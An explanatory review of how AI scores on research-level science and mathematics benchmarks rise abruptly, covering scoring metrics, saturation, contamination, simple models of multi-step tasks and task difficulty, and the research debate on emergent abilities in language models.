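# Threshold effects in AI performance on research-level scientific benchmarks

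## What a benchmark score shows and what counts as a threshold

In 2026 a group of theoretical physicists assembled 50 unpublished research problems to test what AI systems could solve without human help. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, *TheoPhysEval*, 2026). Leading models had scored about 60% in preliminary results in September (Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). The test was nearly solved before the physicists released it.

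In a threshold effect, AI systems succeed on a modest share of tasks and soon afterwards on most of them, or on harder ones. Scores on hard scientific tests have often risen this way, from a small share of the tasks to nearly all of them within months. The systems could have suddenly become more able, but the rise could also come from the way people build and score the tests, or from people noticing late what the systems could already do. Distinguishing these explanations requires some care about what a score measures.

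### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. People usually liken benchmarks to standardized tests in schools. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, is a good example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs it and describes the procedure in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The benchmark has 338 original problems by expert mathematicians, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and the 43 hardest in Tier 4. A model receives one problem, reasons about it, runs Python code where that helps, and submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct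 answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The score is the share of problems answered correctly.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step calculation and gets the last one wrong receives the same zero as a model that could not begin. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) examines this loss of information in benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps. In one rerun, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests did not score.

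Models also give different answers on different attempts at the same question, so evaluators often run each problem several times. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model attempts four problems four times each, and solves problem A four times, B three times, C once and D never, it has 8 correct answers out of 16, so its mean@4 is 50%. It solved three of the four problems at least once, so its pass@4 is 75%. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share of problems that the model solves on all k attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass^k as a pessimistic bound on ability. This model's pass^4 is 25%, because it solved only problem A on every attempt.

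When evaluators have more than k attempts on record, they need a formula for pass@k. If a model made n attempts at a problem and c of them succeeded, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging over the problems gives pass@k for the benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this estimator because the obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, comes out too low on average. With 8 successes in 32 attempts, the formula puts pass@4 at 70.5% and the shortcut at 68.4%.

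That difference is small compared with the difference between one attempt and many. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in a single run, 39% in at least one of four runs and 46% in at least one of 32. In Epoch AI's *Math competitions*, GPT-5 scored 69% at one difficulty level of competition mathematics, although it solved every problem at that level at least once in four tries. A model that can solve the problems but does so inconsistently could raise its average a lot through better reliability alone. But when Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten of the FrontierMath problems that no run had solved, it solved none of them.

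One practical warning follows. Anyone who compares last year's mean@4 with this year's pass@4 will find progress even if the model is the same.

### Exam questions, closed-ended research problems and open problems

A closed-ended problem has a definite answer that the person who sets it already knows. Exam questions and most research-level benchmark problems are closed-ended. An exam question tests a method taught in a course, and a worked solution is often public, whereas a closed-ended research problem is the kind that comes up in a scientist's own work. Chandra and colleagues call theirs "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days.

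Even so, the question setter has always chosen the question, established that it has an answer, and worded it so that there is only one. Those steps are a large part of ordinary research.

An open problem is one that nobody had solved when the AI received it. There is no answer key, so test builders look for problems whose solutions they can check without one. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical problems that humans have tried and failed to solve, but whose proposed solutions a computer program can check. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) offers 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, with preference also given to those that allow comparatively clear checks.

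Failure on an open problem is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the problem is or whether it has a solution in the form asked for. Success is more informative, but each problem can be solved for the first time only once. After someone publishes the solution, the problem becomes a closed-ended one whose answer may be in later models' training data.

### Saturation and contamination

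A benchmark is useful for comparison only while models score differently on it. It is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index approaches 1 as the gap closes. The standard error is larger than usual because the paper treats a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the comparison. On a benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92% give an index of about 0.86, which the paper classes as high saturation. If the fifth-best score is 80% instead, the index is about 0.11, which it classes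 as low.

By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. However, the index has no separate term for distance from a perfect score, so five models bunched at 20% would look at least as saturated as five bunched at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues recognize this problem and call a tie below the ceiling "stagnation". The distinction matters for thresholds because a stagnant benchmark has plenty of room for a sudden rise when a better model arrives, while a saturated one has almost none.

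A ceiling can come from the grading rather than the tasks. ALE-Bench sets programming problems with contest scores. When Hu graded its ten best agents only on whether they beat the median human, they tied, but the contest scores distinguished them.

Even tests that experts designed to be very hard now saturate quickly. Epoch AI considers GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, clearly saturated, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in *GPT-6 Astra*.

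Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, so its score overstates its ability. If a benchmark's questions leak between one generation of models and the next, the result can look just like a threshold. Tests that draw on textbooks and old exams are most at risk. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about three widely used physics benchmarks. Builders respond by keeping questions private or by using unpublished results, but neither method rules out contamination. Some of the physicists who contributed to the 50 problems had used AI tools to work out their answers, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out a leak. In the sample of Akhtar and colleagues, private tests also seem to saturate about as readily as public ones, though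 only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

A jump in ability is a gain well above the earlier trend. No single benchmark can establish one, because all models too weak for the test score zero and all models too strong for it score 100%, however much their abilities differ. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by putting about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. A jump should appear on such a scale as a break from the trend, and preferably on several independent scales at about the same time.

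Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for breaks of this sort in four measures of progress. It fitted different curves to older results and checked which best predicted newer ones. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for conventional language models and a higher, steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On the fourth, a set of coding tasks that allows five submissions and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. This is decent evidence for a real jump around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, which the first three measures mostly cover.

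There is a second check, which looks at individual problems. When a score goes up, one can ask how many of the newly solved problems no model had ever solved before. If the answer is none, Epoch AI would put the whole gain down to reliability. Reliability is worth having, but it is a different thing from a new ability. (Researchers also use the term "emergent abilities" for abilities reported as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, where the comparison runs across the size of models and not across time.)

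A jump in score is a steep rise in a benchmark result, whether or not ability jumped. Evaluators identify one by testing successive frontier models, the most capable at the time of their release, on the same questions under the same rules and finding a large difference between one model and the next. Sometimes an apparent jump is a gradual rise that looks steep because the models in between weren't tested.

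The condition "same questions under the same rules" matters because a score can change when the model does not. Ansari and colleagues report an example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had a published average of 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges. Physicists then repaired faulty questions, worked out their own reference answers and graded new runs of the same model, which averaged 87.5%. The two averages cover different sets, of 70 and 54 challenges, so the difference between them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the corrections. But none of the increase came from a better model, and a chart of the two scores by date would seem to show a large jump in physics ability.

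Late recognition is a delay between a system becoming able to do something and people noticing. The best evidence for it would be an old model that, on a new and valid test, does what experts said at the time it could not do. The claim that recognition was late does not hold if the old model fails the test, or if the experts had recorded a roughly correct prediction beforehand.

In the CritPt case, physicists who used the models in their own work were already reporting strong performance while the published scores suggested weakness. People who relied on the scores therefore learned what the models could do later than some users did.

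The three can occur together. A new model may be better than the trend predicted, a benchmark may exaggerate the improvement, and most of a scientific field may hear about it a year later.

### The threshold claim in a testable form

"AI crosses thresholds on scientific tests" is too loose a claim to check. (AI companies use "capability threshold" in their safety policies for something else, a level of ability that triggers safeguards, as with the "dangerous capability thresholds" in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026).)

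The weak form of the threshold claim is that scores on a benchmark rise fast once frontier models have their first successes on it. Anyone testing this has to fix the numbers beforehand. One reasonable choice would be to measure the time from when the best mean@k passes 10% to when it reaches 90% of the attainable score, and to count anything under a year as fast. The attainable score can be below 100% because some questions are flawed, and Epoch AI had to address errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026. The sample also has to include every benchmark that passed 10%, even those where progress stalled, because the weak form is false if scores on many benchmarks stay at 30% for years. A list of famous saturated benchmarks would contain only completed rises, so it couldn't show how often a rise stops halfway.

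It may hold because a model that solves a problem even once, on a test where lucky guesses are very rare, can evidently produce the right ideas, and its successor will probably produce them more often. When Epoch AI made this argument in October 2025, no model had scored above 29% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 in a single run, but together the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once.

The strong form of the claim is that early success on one benchmark predicts success on harder problems, such as a harder tier, open problems or whole research projects. This is much more difficult to show, because nearly all AI scores rise with time. Success on an easy test will usually precede success on a hard one, even if the easy test doesn't help predict when the later success will come. To support the strong form, early scores have to predict later success better than the general trend alone.

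FrontierMath fits the strong form without proving it. Less than a year after that 29% on Tiers 1–3, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the harder Tier 4. Theoretical physics fits less well so far. Chandra and colleagues point out that agents with near-perfect scores on their calculations had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field on their own, and they suggest that choosing a good question is a separate skill. A few months without a breakthrough is weak evidence against the strong form in physics, but several years without one, long after scores on the calculations had saturated, would be strong evidence.

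## Theory: how steady improvement produces a sudden rise in scores

A benchmark score can rise suddenly while the model improves at a constant pace. This happens when a task needs many correct steps in a row, and also when the tasks in a benchmark are about equally difficult. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long the rise should take, and a much faster rise is a reason to look for another cause.

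### Chains of steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is p^n. With 20 steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes 12% of tasks. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%, so raising per-step accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 90% to 99%, raises the completion rate by 70 points.

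The formula also gives the length of task that a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for n, showing that success falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When p is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Accuracy on single steps can therefore appear to level off while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing.

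Sinha and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words, and asked for the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 could total lists of up to 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet could manage 432 words. If every step was equally reliable, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude about one in 1,900. A test of single steps would have to distinguish 99.99% accuracy from 99.95% to detect any difference between the two models.

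Suppose a task is a chain of steps and the error rate per step halves at regular intervals. Halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the length of the task, which replaces the success rate by its square root. A score of 1% becomes 10%, then 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 halvings, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000. A longer chain delays the rise but doesn't make it any quicker once it starts. Charts of p^n against p can mislead on this point because they get steeper as n grows.

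Regular halving of the error rate is a strong assumption. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a standard scaling law that each halving takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If errors keep halving every few months, much of the improvement must come from better methods.

### Error correction and unequal steps

Real models can correct their own mistakes. If a model corrects a share c of its errors as it works, its chance of failing at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With 20 steps and p = 0.90, correcting 80% of the errors raises the chance of success from 12% to 67%, although the model is no more accurate on its first try at each step.

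Repair matters even more in long runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of causing failure. Suppose the model also has a 50% chance per step of repairing an error. Then only about one error in eleven is fatal, and over a long run the model does about as well as one that has 99.7% reliable steps but can't repair errors. A model that learned to check its own work could improve on every kind of long task at once. That would be a real jump in ability, but it would be hard to distinguish from a gradual fall in errors using scores alone.

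Dependence between steps can also lower success rates on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that models answering without prior reasoning then made more mistakes, while reasoning models from the same family did not. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small reasoning model chains of arithmetic in which the 24-step task was the first half of the 48-step task. In one experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the loss seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Because p fell as n grew, a forecast from short tasks would have overestimated success on long ones.

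*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older or smaller models and also found that the formula p^n, which assumes the same accuracy p at each of n steps, overestimates success on long tasks. The formula fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 cases. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered from a mistake. One of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, followed a hidden trail of eight links in 87% of trials. From that rate, the formula predicts 76% success on 16 links, but the model succeeded in only 13% of trials.

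Steps also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* is based on the extreme case, in which only the hardest step matters. The chance of success is then M/(M + T), where M is the strength of the model and T is the length of the task, since a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard step. To go from 10% to 90%, M/T has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. That takes 6.3 doublings, compared with 4.4 for a chain of equal steps, so the score rises more slowly when only the hardest step matters.

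Better accuracy on single steps may not explain every large gain on long tasks. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model that learned to chain commands on a computer's command line. Between the first and third rounds of training, its accuracy rose by 21 points on chains of six commands and by at most 4 on chains of four or fewer. Under p^n, better accuracy on single commands could produce this pattern, but accuracy on the longer chains also rose where the model could already write every command correctly by itself, so it had become better at combining them too.

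The chain formula applies to tasks that one mistake can ruin, and not every task gets harder as it gets longer. In *StepBench* (2026), a test on everyday procedures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put the steps in exactly the reference order 87% of the time when there were two steps and 33% of the time when there were nine or more. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash was better at spotting an incorrect step in long procedures than in short ones.

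### From steps to whole tasks

Most real work isn't divided into countable steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses time instead. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

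Ord tried this on data from METR, a research nonprofit that times human experts on software tasks and tests AI models on the same ones. The constant rate fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. If the rate is constant, the longest task a model can do with 80% success should be 0.32 times as long as the longest it can do with 50%. The measured ratio was 0.25 for the best model at the time.

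Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after a closer analysis found that success fell off more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. This suggested that the failure rate declines as a task goes on (Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). Zhao objects that success curves cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The hard tasks fail early, so successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper. The objection is mathematically correct, so the chain formula needs to be used alongside a second formula that allows for differences between tasks.

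### Tasks of different difficulty

An athlete in training can jump a little higher every month, but *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A benchmark is like a row of hurdles of different heights, and the score is the share the athlete clears.

Let a be the model's ability and b the difficulty of a task, measured in the same units. Luck enters each attempt as a random amount e with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the model solves the task if a + e is greater than b. Let the difficulties follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation d. The condition for success is the same as b − e < a. Because b and e are independent and normal, b − e is also normal, with mean m and variance d² + s². The expected share of tasks solved is therefore

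Φ((a − m) / √(d² + s²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The combined spread of difficulty and luck is w = √(d² + s²). The score is 10% when ability is 1.28w below the mean difficulty and 90% when it is 1.28w above. If ability grows by r units a month, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.56w/r months.

If ability and difficulty are measured in doublings of task length, and models gain one doubling every four months, the length of the rise can be calculated. With s = 1, it takes about 14 months when d = 1 (w = 1.41) and about 32 months when d = 3 (w = 3.16). The table shows both benchmarks from the day each reaches 10%, alongside a chain of equal steps whose error rate halves every four months.

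| Months after reaching 10% | Chain of equal steps | Narrow spread (d = 1, s = 1) | Wide spread (d = 3, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 32% | 28% | 17% |
| 8 | 56% | 55% | 26% |
| 12 | 75% | 80% | 37% |
| 16 | 87% | 94% | 49% |
| 24 | 96% | over 99% | 73% |
| 32 | 99% | over 99% | 89% |

The model improves at the same rate in every column, but its progress would look like a breakthrough on the narrow benchmark and solid but unexciting on the wide one.

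*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* takes fitted curves for 14 models from METR's data. The curves imply a combined spread of about 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, even among tasks that take humans equally long, which is close to the wide case. At one doubling every four months, scores on a benchmark of only one-hour software tasks would take roughly two to three years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Most of that spread seems to come from differences between tasks rather than luck. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at cases where METR ran the same model on the same task several times. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of these cases, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on the model and the length of the task. Their statistical model averages success over normally distributed difficulties, much as the formula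 above does.

These figures make a rise within months harder to explain. At one doubling every four months, the rise takes less than a year only if w is below about 1.2 doublings, which means typical tasks can differ from the average by little more than a factor of two, including variation due to luck. That is possible if the problem setters all aim at the same level of difficulty. Otherwise, ability in that field must be growing faster, or a new model must have brought a real jump in ability.

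Leading models' scores on the 50 physics problems of Chandra and colleagues rose from about 60% in September 2026 to 98% by October. The same rise takes ten months even in the narrow example. A new model can deliver several months of progress on the day of its release, and the preliminary runs may not match the final ones, but steady improvement at the example's rate still does not explain the whole rise.

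### What the first 10% reveals

A model's ability grows at the same rate r before and after its score reaches 10%. That score only means that the model's ability is 1.28w below the average difficulty. In the narrow example, deleting the easiest tenth of the problems would lower the score to about 6%, but it wouldn't change the model's chance of solving each remaining problem, then or later.

The 10% mark doesn't reveal w either, and in the table the difference in w puts the score 16 months later at 94% in one case and 49% in the other. Earlier scores help estimate w. In the normal model, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 3.3 times as long as the rise from 2% to 10%, so a benchmark that took four months for the earlier rise should take about 13 for the later one. Repeated attempts also help, because they show how much of the spread is luck.

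This kind of forecast is less reliable when the test is small. On a benchmark of 50 problems, a score of 10% is five correct answers, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. In the narrow example, moving from the bottom of that range to the top takes roughly five months. A score of 2% on the same test is only one correct answer, so the interval between 2% and 10% is too uncertain to be of much use in a forecast.

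Luck also makes the first success come earlier. When a model is well below the level of the test, all its correct answers come from unusually good attempts or unusually easy problems. A larger s produces more of these early successes, but it also delays the end of the rise because a capable model still makes mistakes. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore reach 10% on the same day for different reasons.

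### When early success misleads

The forecast assumes that the difficulties form a single hump. Suppose instead that 15% of the problems are comparable to 15-minute exercises and 85% to 64-hour projects, with d = s = 1 within each group. The gap between the groups is eight doublings. At one doubling every four months, the score takes about 21 months to go from 10% to 20%, because the model has run out of easy problems and can't yet do the hard ones. It then goes from 20% to 90% in about 16 months, but the timing of this rise is unrelated to the early success. A forecaster who saw the first 10% and assumed a single narrow hump would have expected the score to reach 90% 14 months later, which is almost two years too early.

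A long tail of very hard tasks has the opposite effect. The score climbs quickly and then stalls at, say, 80%, because the remaining tasks are much harder. Broken tasks cap the score permanently. METR (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that levels off at 98% because of faulty tasks. On that benchmark, the measured length of task that models can complete with 99% reliability would be zero, however good the models were.

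Even without such flaws, the upper end of the curve is hard to predict. Ord finds that two curves that fit METR's data almost equally well give estimates of the task length at 99% reliability that differ by a factor of 20. A forecast of when a score will reach 99% can therefore be nearly useless even if the forecast for 50% is good.

Some tasks need a skill that the early successes did not test. METR notes that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months requires collaboration. If a model is bad at working with others, its progress on self-contained tasks is weak evidence of how it would do on such a project. In the formula, the project has a different a, which grows at its own rate.

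### Why the strong form needs a common scale

The weak form of the threshold claim concerns one benchmark, so the units of difficulty hardly matter. They matter more for the strong form, which compares two benchmarks. If benchmark B is harder than benchmark A and task difficulty has the same spread on both, the delay between reaching 10% on A and reaching 10% on B is (m_B − m_A)/r. For example, if the tasks on B are equivalent to tasks 64 times as long as those on A, the difference is six doublings, and at one doubling every four months the delay is two years.

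This calculation works only if the same units apply to both sets of tasks and the same ability solves both. If we know only that B is harder, we can predict that success on A will probably come first, but not whether success on B will follow two months or twenty years later.

Human working time is the leading candidate for a common unit of task difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the successes and failures of many models to estimate how difficult tasks are for AI. It then fits a straight line between that difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. If the same line holds for a new benchmark, AI results on that benchmark can be converted into human hours.

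Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI barely changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so the line isn't straight everywhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the line, and they point to cases where human time predicts AI success poorly, including METR's own attempt to extend the method to video understanding.

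Epoch AI's common scale does not use human time. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope corresponds to 1/w, so scores can rise faster on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI itself calls a single ability number for each model oversimplified. A common scale also covers only the benchmarks in its data. Extending it to open problems or whole research projects requires results on them, and very few exist when models first succeed on an easier test.

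### The chess analogy

*Horses*, a short essay from December 2025 by Jones, an early researcher at Anthropic, argues that steady progress in machines led to sudden equality with humans in chess. According to the essay, chess computers gained 50 Elo points a year. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. The title refers to American horses, 90% of which disappeared between 1930 and 1950 after two centuries of gradual improvement in engines.

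Elo is the standard rating system in chess, and its formula allows a check. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. An expected score of 10% corresponds to a deficit of about 382 points and 90% to a lead of 382. The computer has to gain about 763 points, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years would bring it from 10% to only 66%. For the essay's dates to work, computers would have had to gain about 76 points a year.

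The history of chess also suggests a slower change, over about 18 years. Several grandmasters had lost games to computers by 1989, according to *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion eight years later, and computers took about another ten years to become completely dominant.

The argument still holds in outline, because a constant gain in rating does produce an S-shaped curve in results. But the rise in chess engines' results against humans took 15 years, which is sudden only compared with the whole history of chess machines. Fogelson and colleagues use chess to make the related point that the win rate has a ceiling but playing strength may not, so engines can keep improving long after their results against humans stop changing.

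The speed of the crossing depends on the rate of improvement. The Elo formula is M/(M + T) in different units, so 763 points is the same factor of 81 in strength, or 6.3 doublings. At 50 points a year, a doubling takes about 2.4 years. If strength doubled every four months, the crossing would take 25 months. Jones reports a faster change at Anthropic, where new employees had been bringing Jones technical questions. Within six months of the company's Claude model learning to answer some of them, 80% of the questions had stopped. That figure reflects how quickly colleagues switched to Claude as well as how quickly Claude improved.

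## Controlled experiments: whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow

Researchers can test whether abilities appear suddenly by training models that differ only in size and giving them all the same questions. The debate about sudden gains in AI began in 2022 with comparisons of roughly this kind.

### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They argued that extrapolating from smaller models' results could not predict such abilities. They measured scale by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Their evidence was published results from several model families. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples and then a new question. Scores stayed at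 the level of random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
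| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows how misleading a failure can be. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which was larger, later succeeded without the design change they had proposed.

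Wei and colleagues treated these sizes as changeable, since better training data can give a smaller model the same ability. They also anticipated the main objection, that scoring only exact answers could hide gradual gains. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they measured the loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. Among small models, the loss fell as size increased, even though scores had not yet improved. But they thought scoring could only partly explain the sudden rises at best, because some multiple-choice tasks showed the same pattern without requiring a long exact answer.

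### Whether the scoring creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the objection experimentally. They start from the premise that a model's loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. If an answer counts only when every token is right, the success rate follows the chain-of-steps formula and can rise steeply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden because it cannot distinguish a very low success rate from zero. Testing only a few large models has a similar effect, because most of the rise may fall between two of them.

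Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions, and even the smallest models then did better than chance on exact answers, so the earlier scores of zero had come partly from having too few questions.

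This is convincing for arithmetic, but only four models were available, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest two differ in size by a factor of 26, and it is impossible to tell from these results whether the change between them was smooth.

The survey of BIG-Bench covered 39 scoring rules, and at most five of them produced a sudden rise. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei compiled by hand appeared under two rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models. The models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities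 a model assigns and the right answer.

They also deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One experiment used networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they scored the same networks by the share of pictures reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Another experiment had a similar result when it gave credit only for classifying several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake.

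These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but not that every reported jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, accept the argument about metrics but point out that the practical problem remains, because the outcome people care about is often all-or-nothing. A physicist who needs the result of a calculation gains little from a model that gets most of the symbols right. A smoother score could help forecast when correct answers will arrive, but would not make their arrival less sudden. Such forecasts are not always possible either. Wei and colleagues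 had a smooth measure for their six tasks but could not use it to predict the scale at which scores would rise.

Other researchers found tasks on which improvement stays abrupt under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against training loss, the average loss on the training text. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At a given loss, model size made no difference to the scores. On the two sets of exam questions, improvement still began at about 2.2 when they measured the probability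 of the correct option instead of accuracy. Snell and colleagues also found that a probability-based score began to improve suddenly on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

Du and colleagues found that accuracy climbs gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss falls below 2.2. Simple extrapolation would still miss the rise, because a forecaster with only models above that loss would see a flat line.

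### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A benchmark's average score can also stay flat while performance on its easy and hard questions changes. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025; first posted in 2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. It used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse and then improved for good. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, which kept the average flat. The average began to rise at about the model size where performance on easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo found this pattern, to varying degrees, on six tests.

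One of Wu and Lo's examples helps explain why models can get worse on hard questions. The question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat does *not* flow. On average, smaller models gave a probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "not", and only 18% to the correct answer. A model that knows some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses. Wu and Lo suggest that results on easy questions follow a known pattern in machine learning, in which models of intermediate size fit noise in their training data and larger ones recover.

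Wu and Lo then used this pattern to predict the rise. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the size at which accuracy starts to rise sharply. It fits one curve to the easy third of the questions and another to the hard third, extends both to larger models and averages them. It then converts the result back into accuracy, using the relationship between the two scores among the smaller models. They report that the method predicted the rise well on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian.

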